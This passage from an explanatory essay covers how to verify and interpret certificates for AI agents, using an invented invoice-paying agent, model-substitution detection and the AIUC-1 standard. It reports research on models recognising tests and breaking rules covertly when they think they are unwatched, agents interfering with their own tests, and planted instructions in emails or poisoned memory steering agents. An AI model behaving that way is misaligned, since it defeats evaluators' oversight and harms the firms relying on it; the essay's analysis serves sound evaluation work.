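A firm that used this system would have evidence of a match for every answer. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's servers. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, while the graphics processor produced 202. At those rates, 1,000 tokens of work on one invoice would cost about six cents and take nine minutes. The researchers expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about fivefold.

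The firm must trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such chips. The prototype also needed a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The system can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full one, and it treats a test of the compressed model as a good approximation of a test of the full one. The 7.5-point gap casts doubt on that, so an operator should deploy the same version that the auditor tested. Zhou adds that an agent in an enclave is still a threat if it can silently gain new tools. The invoice agent's controlling software would therefore have to run in the enclave too.

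**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a digest. It then produces a proof that running those weights on the given input gives the given output. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker. A provider could prove its test results this way, and later its answers to customers.

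The obstacle is that these proofs are slow to produce. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system, zkLLM, needs several minutes to produce a proof for a model of 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If each invoice in a 3,000-invoice test took five minutes, the proofs would take more than ten days on one machine. An issuer might accept that delay for a single test, but few firms would accept a wait of several minutes for every payment. The proof also covers only the model's calculation, so the operator could still have changed the tools, and a dishonest issuer could have chosen easy invoices.

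**Replay.** A verifier can repeat some of the agent's recorded jobs with the declared model and look for differences. Suppose the operator uses a different model for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of jobs, and every such job would show a difference. The chance that *n* randomly chosen jobs all match is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. After *n* matches, the verifier can therefore conclude with confidence $1-\alpha$ that

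$$\varepsilon \le 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

By Zhou's bound, 100 matches give 95% confidence that the operator uses another model for at most 3% of jobs. But even the genuine model does not repeat its outputs exactly, and Zhou found that consistency varied 5.8-fold across nine models. The verifier also needs its own access to the genuine model. If it repeats the jobs through a provider that has swapped the model, both runs will come from the swapped model and may well agree.

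### Testing for a substituted model

A customer can also check for a swapped model without the provider's help, by sending questions and analysing the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a reference copy of the model, to test whether both could come from the same distribution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) described how a provider could defeat such tests, for example by recognising test questions and using the genuine model only for those.

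Researchers have since found apparent substitution in commercial use. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. 187 research papers had used these services. The researchers tested three of them closely at 24 endpoints (the addresses at which a service offers a particular model). They sent each endpoint questions that bring out differences between models and compared the answers with a database.

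At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers looked like those of a different model. For instance, two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of a small open model. At three more endpoints, the model looked right, but its answers were unusually far from the official ones. The three services tested were popular but unofficial, so these rates are weak evidence about access through a model's own developer or an established cloud company.

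Identifying the model was also not enough to predict its performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the identification test found the right model at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Different models can also score alike. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions. A firm that compared only those scores would probably miss the swap.

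To measure their methods' errors, Zhang and colleagues built three honest and three dishonest endpoints. The identification test wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. A flag from the identification test therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.03, or about 32. If one provider in twenty substitutes models, a flag raises the probability of substitution from 5% to about 63%, which is enough to justify investigating the provider but not accusing it.

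A provider can hide a swap better by replacing only some of the answers. If a tenth of the invoice agent's decisions came from a model with the unreliable agent's error rate, its serious errors would rise from 0.1% to 0.19%. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. For an answer of *L* tokens, the score is

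$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ measures how improbable the model finds the token that actually appeared, $H_t$ is the average value of this measure to expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall and then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote part of the batch.

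The company tried the test on 26 endpoints that it classed as honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at every one. With 200 questions, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 and took a few minutes of computing. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, from the developer's own platform and with ordinary user settings. In that setting it never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When the same older release came from another provider, the test detected a 10% substitution 69% of the time.

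Changed settings can also look like a changed model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged 78% of real model substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of changes to the same model's reasoning effort. An auditor trying to catch a fraudulent provider would count those reasoning-effort flags as false alarms. The invoice firm would probably want them, because the laboratory tested the agent at one reasoning effort.

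### What no manifest covers

Even if every listed part matches, some things that affect a payment are outside the list.

The agent may call a remote tool that another company runs, such as a service that looks up bank accounts. Zhou computes a digest of the source code if a tool is open, but only of its public description (name, version and request format) if it is closed. If the company changes how the service treats a missing account number without changing the description, the digest will still match. The operator can reduce this risk by running important tools itself, or by regularly sending a remote tool questions with known answers.

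The agent also reads text written after the laboratory's test, such as new invoices and suppliers' emails. Some of this text may contain a fraudster's instructions to the agent. Zhou cites recordings of agents in which attacks through planted text succeeded in every trial run without defences. A laboratory cannot list future emails in a manifest, but it can include hostile emails in the test. The operator can also have the controlling software take account numbers only from an approved list.

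Memory is harder to handle, because the agent needs it to change. Zhou deliberately leaves memory out of the digest, since otherwise the agent would lose access after almost every job. As a result, an agent still passes after a hostile customer has filled its memory with false approvals. Schnabl and colleagues instead start every session with an empty memory, which would make the invoice agent forget the suppliers' account numbers. A compromise would be to keep the account numbers in a separate signed file that changes only with a person's approval, and let the rest of the memory grow.

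Many operators rent their model from a provider and cannot inspect its weights, so they take the name and version in the manifest on trust. Only the provider can run the model in an enclave or produce a zero-knowledge proof. The method in *API-TAIL* does not help, because the auditor needs the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for evidence of a model swap in the reasoning summaries that some hosted models return with their answers. For most rented models, the operator has to rely on the provider's contract and on watching for changes in behaviour.

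### Expiry, revocation and new tests

An observer can detect changes in a model without access to its weights by comparing its current behaviour with its past behaviour. Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues sent a single letter to 189 endpoints and requested one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so they reported a change only when the average shifted far beyond its usual range. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

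The rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one before a certificate expired would be 58% for a one-year certificate and 19% for a 90-day one. Rates varied a lot between providers. Chauvin and colleagues found nine suspected changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and none across OpenAI's 19. No provider confirmed the details of a change, and some of the 37 suspected changes may have been new hardware or software that did not affect the quality of the answers.

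Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities that this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the text of the replies. It looks for questions where two possible next tokens have almost equal probability, since even a tiny change to the model can then alter the reply. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints and estimated that it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of questions for every endpoint and adds up the evidence as replies arrive, so it can flag a change at any time. An issuer could record a model's replies on the day of the test and use them as the baseline for either method.

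Expiry limits the harm from unnoticed changes. Sharif's draft suggests certificates of 1 to 24 hours for agents that do a single task, 7 to 30 days for agents that last for a session, and 90 to 365 days for permanent ones. An issuer can renew a certificate without repeating the test if it has fresh evidence that nothing has changed, but without that evidence, renewal only extends the expiry date.

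Revocation deals with problems that somebody has noticed. Sharif recommends that counterparties check for it at every interaction and that issuers update the status within 60 seconds. If a thousand copies of the invoice agent pay 30,000 invoices a day, they send about 21 payments a minute. If the firms checked only once a day, up to 30,000 payments could go out after a revocation. The draft also describes an emergency switch that halts an agent at once. If the platform can't reach the switch, it must treat the agent as revoked, which is safer but could stop every payment when one server fails.

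Revoking a certificate does not always mean that the agent needs a new test:

| Event | How somebody might find out | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The operator edits the instructions or adds a tool | The digest no longer matches | A new test, unless the issuer approved that kind of change in advance |
| The provider changes the model | A change detector raises an alarm | Suspend the certificate and repeat part of the test, then all of it if the results differ |
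| Another company changes a remote tool | Known questions get new answers | Test the payments that depend on the tool |
| A hostile customer fills the memory | Logs or complaints | Suspend the certificate until the operator restores a clean memory |
| A thief copies the agent's private key | The key signs something the agent did not send | Revoke the certificate and issue one for a new key, without a new test |
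| The laboratory finds a mistake in its test | Its own review | Revoke every certificate that depends on the mistake |

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which probably do not include the invoice agent. After a "substantial modification", such a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

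Under the Act, the need for a new assessment thus depends on the effect of a change, which a digest cannot show. This spares operators many pointless tests, but someone has to judge whether a change matters, usually the company that would pay for the new assessment. With a certificate, the issuer could make that judgment instead whenever the digest changes. It could also test the invoice agent with the second check starting at €1,000 and again at €10,000, and certify both versions. The operator could then switch between them without a new test.

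## What a pass certificate tells a counterparty

Suppose the invoice firm has checked every signature and digest, and the agent offering to pay its bills is the one the laboratory tested. The firm still has to decide how much the pass should change its trust in the agent. That depends on what the laboratory claimed and how easily a bad agent could have passed.

### The claim that the issuer signs

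A pass certificate is an issuer's statement that one configuration met the mark of one test suite, under stated conditions, on a stated date. For the invoice agent, the laboratory might sign this:

> On 3 March 2026, configuration 7c1e made no serious error in the 300 tasks of Invoice Suite 2.1. It began with a clean memory, could pay at most €10,000 per invoice, and took the test once.

People tend to read at least four further claims into a statement like this, including that the agent is safe. But the laboratory counted only wrong payments, so an agent that also emailed the firm's supplier list to a stranger could have passed.

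A pass also doesn't show that the agent will be good at the reader's own task. Suppose the agent mishandles 20% of handwritten invoices and the test suite contains none. It may well pass, but a firm that receives a tenth of its invoices in handwriting will see serious errors in 2% of all its payments, twice the rate of the unreliable agent in the example.

Readers of a certificate also expect the agent to behave the same way tomorrow. Even if nobody changes its configuration, fraudsters may invent a kind of forgery in April that no task in the March test suite resembles.

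Finally, the laboratory examined the software, not the company that operates it. A pass can make the operator look honest, but an operator with an accurate certificate could still be overcharging its customers or selling their payment data.

### Three hundred tasks without a serious error

If an agent makes a serious error with probability *p* on each task, and errors on different tasks are independent, it gets through 300 tasks without one with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the error rate at which only 5% of agents would get through, set this equal to 0.05:

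$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The laboratory can therefore state with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below about 1%, provided that the tasks resemble real work. The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above that limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular agent is below the limit, which the firm can't work out without also knowing how common bad agents are.

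At the example's error rates of 0.1% and 1%, the chances that a reliable and an unreliable agent pass are

$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 15. It raises the probability that the agent is reliable from 50% to about 94%. The firm should now expect one or two serious errors per thousand invoices instead of five or six.

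The same pass gives a counterparty less assurance when fewer agents in the market are reliable. If only one in ten were reliable, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and a pass would raise the probability that the agent is reliable to just 63%.

A failure lowers the firm's belief that the agent is reliable only from 50% to about 21%, because 26% of reliable agents also fail. The laboratory could lengthen the test to 3,000 tasks, but if it still allowed no serious errors, 95% of reliable agents would fail. Allowing up to ten would be better, because nearly every reliable agent would then pass, but only about one unreliable agent in 50,000 would. The longer test would need ten times as many tasks, and somebody has to write and check each one.

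### Retakes

Because a quarter of reliable agents fail the 300-task test through bad luck, it seems fair to let them try again. But suppose the laboratory allows ten attempts, each with fresh tasks, and the operator shows the firm only the pass. A reliable agent will almost certainly pass at least once. An unreliable one will do so with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.5 and the firm's belief to about 72%. The certificate looks exactly the same as before.

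Disclosing the failures restores much of the certificate's value as evidence. If the firm knows that the agent failed once and then passed, the likelihood ratio is about 4, and the belief is 80%. An operator that discloses one failure thus offers better evidence than one that may have tried ten times and won't say. The firm should ask how many attempts there were, and a careful issuer would print the number on the certificate. To make the number trustworthy, the issuer has to register each attempt before it starts, so that nobody can abandon one that is going badly and leave it out of the count.

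If the operator finds out why the agent paid a forged invoice and fixes the fault, the retake tests a new agent. A clean first attempt on fresh tasks should then get the full ratio of 15. If the laboratory reuses the old tasks, the operator may have fixed only the agent's behaviour on those tasks.

An operator can get the same advantage by submitting ten different agents and advertising the one that passes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case, in which Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The site let some developers test many versions and publish only the results they liked. The best of 27 scores will usually overstate that version's ability, even if each score was measured fairly, because the developer selects for luck as well as ability.

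### Paying to take the test

Issuers can discourage bad agents from taking the test by charging for each attempt. The reasoning comes from *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which Michael Spence asked why employers would pay educated workers more if their education taught them nothing useful.

In Spence's example, half-hidden among the applicants are workers who produce 1 unit and workers who produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first kind *y* and the second kind only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker will not bother if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and a more productive one will study if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when

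$$1 < y^* < 2.$$

Employers can then tell better workers from worse ones by their diplomas, even though studying has made nobody more productive. This works because education is easier for the better workers.

Test fees can have the same effect. Suppose one attempt at the invoice test costs €5,000. An operator that keeps trying until its agent passes will need 1.35 attempts on average if the agent is reliable and about 20 if it is not, so the average total fees are roughly €6,800 and €102,000. If a certificate brings in €50,000 of extra profit, only the reliable agent's operator has a reason to start. At €500 an attempt, the unreliable agent's operator would expect to pay about €10,000 in total, so it would also have a reason to keep trying until it passes.

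The operator of a software agent can weaken the signal in two ways that the workers in Spence's model could not. It can build its own imitation of the test and rehearse on it cheaply, then pay the official fee only when a pass is likely. It can also run thousands of copies of the agent on one certificate. The profit from passing grows with the number of copies while the fee stays the same, so with enough copies even twenty attempts are worth paying for. A limit on attempts, or a published count of them, therefore protects the firm better than a high fee.

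A fee also cannot deter an operator that has never measured its agent's error rate and applies in good faith.

### Faults in the test

The calculations so far assume that the laboratory tested the agent properly. A firm that relies on an agent because it passed is assuming that the suite measures the right thing, that the scoring is sound, that the agent had not seen the tasks before, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The table shows how some faults affect the 300-task test, each taken alone and with one attempt.

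| Fault | Reliable agents that pass | Unreliable agents that pass | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4.9% | 15 | 94% |
| The scorer misses half of all serious errors | 86% | 22% | 3.9 | 79% |
| The agent already knows the answers to 200 tasks | 90% | 37% | 2.5 | 71% |
| The suite is really 30 invoices, each in ten near-identical versions | 97% | 74% | 1.3 | 57% |

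Near-duplicate tasks do the most harm here, and they are easy to produce by accident, because a laboratory short of real invoices will be tempted to take a few and change the names and amounts. An agent that handles one of ten such versions correctly will also handle the other nine, so the ten effectively count as one task. For a suite of effectively 30 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is nearly 10%.

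Faulty scoring is common in published tests of agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found serious problems in most. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, some requests are impossible, and the correct result is an unchanged database. The scoring counted an empty reply to such a request as a success, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks. Across the benchmarks, such faults could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

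The invented invoice test has the same weakness. Every serious error in the example is a payment, so an agent that never pays anybody would pass with a perfect record. The laboratory needs a second requirement, such as paying at least 95% of the genuine invoices. A firm that reads only "no serious errors" would not notice if that requirement were missing.

Leaks are hard to prevent once a test is public. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. In nine of its 1,266 problems, the model found the answer in material others had published about the test. Nine problems barely affect the overall score. But when passing requires zero errors, even a few leaked answers could let an unreliable agent pass if they cover the rare forgeries it would otherwise miss. Laboratories can keep their tasks secret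 and write new ones for each attempt, but then outsiders cannot check their quality.

The firm can allow for faults that it cannot identify. Let *q* be the probability that some fault lets every agent pass. An unreliable agent then passes with probability at least *q*, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*q*, however many tasks the test has. With *q* at 5%, the 300-task pass has a ratio of 7.8 instead of 15, and the firm's belief that the agent is reliable is 89%. Lengthening the test to 3,000 tasks raises the ratio only to 20. Beyond a few hundred tasks, a laboratory would usually help its customers more by having an outsider look for faults than by adding tasks.

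### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested, just as people drive more carefully near speed cameras and during a driving exam.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and conversations of both kinds from 61 sources and asked models to rate how likely each was to be a test. The score was how often a randomly chosen test received a higher rating than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on recordings of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

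*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models act on the suspicion that they are being tested, beyond noticing a test when asked. The researchers placed OpenAI models in situations that invited covert rule-breaking, such as hiding information from the user. They then altered the models' written reasoning to express more or less suspicion of a test. The models broke rules covertly less often when the expressed suspicion was increased and more often when it was reduced.

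The problem has probably grown since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests more often than before. In two of Anthropic's BrowseComp problems, the model correctly identified the benchmark it was taking. Agents have also interfered with their own tests.

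For the invoice firm, this matters more for some errors than for others. An agent that misreads a badly scanned 7 as a 1 will do so in the test too, but one that skips a tedious check when it thinks nobody is watching will look reliable in the test and then pay forged invoices at work. In the extreme case, an unreliable agent always recognises the test and performs like a reliable one. Both kinds then pass 74% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass gives the firm no information about which kind it has.

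An agent can recognise a test by invented company names, round amounts on the invoices and a bank connection that never moves any money. A laboratory can make the test harder to detect by using copies of real invoices, making the tools respond as the real ones would, and mixing test invoices into the agent's ordinary work without notice. The agent may still realise it is being tested. Asking it afterwards whether it noticed gives some indication, but its answer may be inaccurate.

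### Why a certifier might publish a pass instead of a score

An issuer that has tested an agent on 300 tasks knows how many invoices the agent refused to pay, which forgeries nearly worked, and whether the agent passed comfortably. A certificate that shows only the pass leaves all this out, and the issuer may have a financial reason to leave it out.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a certifier with no competitors. In a simple example, agents are worth anything from €0 to €100 to a buyer, with every value equally common. Each seller knows what its own agent is worth. The certifier can measure this value perfectly at no cost, and buyers trust it to follow whatever rule it announces.

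Suppose first that the certifier charges €25 for a certificate and publishes exact scores. The better half of the sellers will buy a certificate. The seller of a €50 agent ends up with €25 either way, because with a certificate it gets €50 and pays the €25 fee, and without one it gets €25, the average value of the uncertified half. The certifier earns an average of €12.50 per seller in the market, including those who don't buy a certificate, and no other fee brings in more.

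If the certifier instead gives every agent the same pass, an agent with a pass sells for €50, the overall average. If buyers assume that an agent without a pass is worthless, every seller will pay up to €50 for one. The certifier earns four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing, because every agent on the market has a pass. If some agents were actively harmful, the certifier would fail those, and a pass would mean only that the agent is better than no agent.

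Much of this depends on the assumptions. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can bring back full disclosure. A certifier that had to compensate the customers of bad agents would also want to set a higher pass mark. Sellers may not know what their agents are worth, and buyers are unlikely to treat every uncertified agent as worthless when most agents have no certificate.

There are also innocent reasons for reporting a coarse result. Few buyers know whether 0.785 on AgentBench is good, and a detailed report of successful attacks would help future attackers. A pass can also be very informative if the pass mark is demanding, as in the 300-task test, where the ratio is 15. Before relying on a pass, the buyer should find out how many agents fail. If hardly any do, the ratio can be high only if unreliable agents rarely apply.

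### The AIUC-1 certificate

The best-documented certificate for AI agents comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose standard is called AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and plans to insure, audit and certify agents.

AIUC described the system in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The attached version of the standard has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

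Most of the requirements are for safeguards the vendor must have. For example, the vendor should prevent unsafe use of tools by restricting the agent to approved functions, capping its transactions and logging what it does. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. Six requirements call for testing by outsiders at least every three months, covering hostile inputs, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks the customer defines, invented facts and misuse of tools.

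None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements sets a maximum error rate, so an AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that safeguards exist and have withstood attack. The invented laboratory's certificate was evidence about how often an agent pays the wrong account, and a firm can't calculate that rate from an AIUC-1 certificate.

AIUC says that under its current model, auditors it has accredited assess the safeguards, and AIUC itself runs the recurring technical tests. It then reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, adds that the auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before certification.

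Vendors can fix problems during the certification process. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit computer security body, the process begins with choosing which agents to assess, usually the riskiest ones. AIUC's team then looks for gaps and helps the vendor close them before the full audit. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, also describes a stage at which vendors fix vulnerabilities found in testing.

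This is good for customers, since the agent is presumably better at the end than at the beginning, but it makes the pass harder to interpret. If most vendors who persist for two months eventually get the certificate, it separates those willing to do the work from those who are not, much as education does in Spence's example. How well it separates them depends on how much more the work costs a careless vendor than a careful one.

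A certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months, according to Fin. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements. The vendor receives the certificate, a badge for its website and a full report of the test results. Anyone can see the badge, and since June 2026 companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register of security practices have also been able to display an AIUC-1 mark there. The vendor decides how to share the report. Intercom's *Security & Trust* page, for example, directs customers of the Fin agent to a site where they can browse its compliance documents themselves.

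### What a buyer can learn about a certified product

UiPath sells software that automates office work, including a product that extracts data from documents. A firm that wants help with its invoices might well consider this product. On 9 March 2026, UiPath (2026) announced that it had obtained AIUC-1 certification after an audit by the security firm Schellman.

According to the public announcements, the certificate covers three products: the document extractor, UiPath's agents and its Autopilot assistant. Outside testers tried them on more than 2,000 scenarios. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* lists the dangers the company had in mind, including invented facts, misuse of tools, data leaks and planted instructions. The tests continue every quarter, so at least two more rounds should have taken place by October 2026, and the firm can ask for newer results than those from March.

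The firm can't use the formula for the 300-task test to get an error rate from the 2,000 scenarios, because they are not a random sample of anyone's invoices. The formula would put the error rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence if the agent had handled 2,000 random invoices with no serious error. The scenarios are attacks and awkward situations that somebody chose, spread over several kinds of risk and three products. Some agents may also have failed scenarios at first and passed after repairs. The firm has to read the report to learn how many scenarios went wrong, how badly, and in which product version.

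Even the report cannot cover everything the firm will use, because the firm adds its own instructions, supplier list, payment limits and bank connection when it sets up the software. AIUC's filing likewise proposes stating that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

Sales material tends to make stronger claims. UiPath claims in its announcement that the certification validates that its agents "operate safely and securely". BSI, the British standards body, promotes its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* on its web page as a way to demonstrate that agents are safe and reliable enough for real use. AIUC is more modest, saying that certification "ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria" and should not imply a guarantee of safety. Fin also tells buyers that the certificate is not a blanket guarantee and that they should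 ask for the report. Where these descriptions conflict, the firm should rely on the issuer's, because the issuer is accountable for the certificate.

### The case for AIUC-1 and the criticism

A good argument for AIUC-1 is that the alternative is usually worse. Without it, the invoice firm would have to rely on the vendor's own assurances or a general security audit that didn't test for weaknesses specific to the agent. Few small firms could hire people to attack an agent with thousands of hostile prompts, let alone repeat this every quarter.

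Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues that vendors without safeguards will lose contracts, because large customers want their vendors to have insurance and insurers will demand safeguards before they provide it. The article concedes that insurers do not yet have sophisticated models of the risks of advanced AI. Until they do, they can neither reward good behaviour properly nor give buyers a credible signal of quality, so a low premium today is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

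The security specialist Lenny Zeltser is more cautious in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He considers the report useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific safeguards, but objects that the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which of its tools and data flows to include. The vendor also picks its auditor, and AIUC both issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage.

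For a buyer, the most important objection is about scope. Fieldguide, itself a certified vendor, warns that a company can hold a certificate for a general chatbot while the agent its customers use remains untested. AIUC's filing refers to its own scoping method, so vendors may now have less freedom to choose the scope than Zeltser describes. Either way, the buyer can compare the product names and versions in the report with those in its contract. Zeltser advises that a report that refers only to "the agent" probably does not cover what the buyer uses.

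He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society groups. The July 2026 text supports this warning for the society group, where vendors must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. The warning applies less to the safety group, where three requirements involve outside testing every quarter. The requirements on tools matter most for paying invoices, and they also include testing.

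The firm still lacks an error rate for its own invoices, but it can measure this itself. It probably has several hundred paid invoices from last year for which it knows the right account and amount. It can add some forgeries, disconnect the agent from the bank, and let it process them all. If the agent makes no serious error in 300 varied invoices, the firm has the evidence that the invented laboratory would have sold it, from tasks that resemble its own work and that no vendor could have rehearsed.

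## Passes from several test suites

The operator of the invoice agent may offer the firm three certificates instead of one. Suppose each comes from a 300-task suite that 74% of reliable agents and 4.9% of unreliable ones pass, so each certificate alone has a likelihood ratio of about 15. The other two add less evidence the more they repeat the first.

### Independent and overlapping suites

Suites are independent if, among equally reliable agents, those that pass one are no more likely than the rest to pass another. The firm can then multiply the ratios:

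$$15 \times 15 \times 15 \approx 3{,}400.$$

If each pass is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 15, passing three suites raises the probability that the agent is reliable from 50% to 99.97%. But if all three laboratories use the same 300 tasks, an agent that handles a task the same way every time will pass all three suites if it passes one. The second and third passes then add no evidence, so the likelihood ratio stays at 15 and the probability at 94%.

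Real suites usually fall between these extremes, because laboratories borrow from the same public examples. If an agent makes no serious error on *N* different tasks, the ratio is $(0.999/0.99)^N$, and a task that appears in all three suites counts only once.

| Tasks common to all three suites | Different tasks | Likelihood ratio | Belief after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 3,400 | 99.97% |
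| 100 | 700 | 560 | 99.8% |
| 200 | 500 | 92 | 98.9% |
| 300 | 300 | 15 | 94% |

Suites with no tasks in common can still share a fault. The laboratories may all score answers with the same language model, or their designers may all have overlooked the same kind of forgery. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one such fault lets every agent pass all three suites. The ratio for three passes is then

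$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.74^3}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.049^3} \approx 8.7.$$

A single pass with the same 5% risk has a ratio of 7.8, so the two extra suites add almost nothing. If each suite instead had a separate 5% risk of a fault, the three ratios of 7.8 would multiply to about 475. The firm should therefore look for certificates from laboratories that work differently from each other, even if their suites are shorter.

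There is some evidence that the scoring method matters this much. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked when two benchmarks would rank the models alike. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. When the researchers grouped the benchmarks only by whether a language model scored them, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings. An agent that passes three test suites scored by the same model may simply write the kind of answer that model rates highly.

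Shared content has a similar effect. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were more strongly correlated than the models' general ability could explain. This is probably because MMLU also contains mathematics.

### What the common factor measures

Researchers often study overlap between tests with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations between scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied it to a July 2026 leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The rankings from every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically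 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single dominant factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance across ten benchmarks, but its scores come from the same leaderboard, so it provides little independent confirmation.

The factor seems to largely reflect how new and how big a model is. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied an older leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor there stood in for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting those scores for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The factor still reflects a real difference, because newer and larger models are more capable. But a firm that sees three passes on tests of this kind may learn little more than it could from the model's release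 date.

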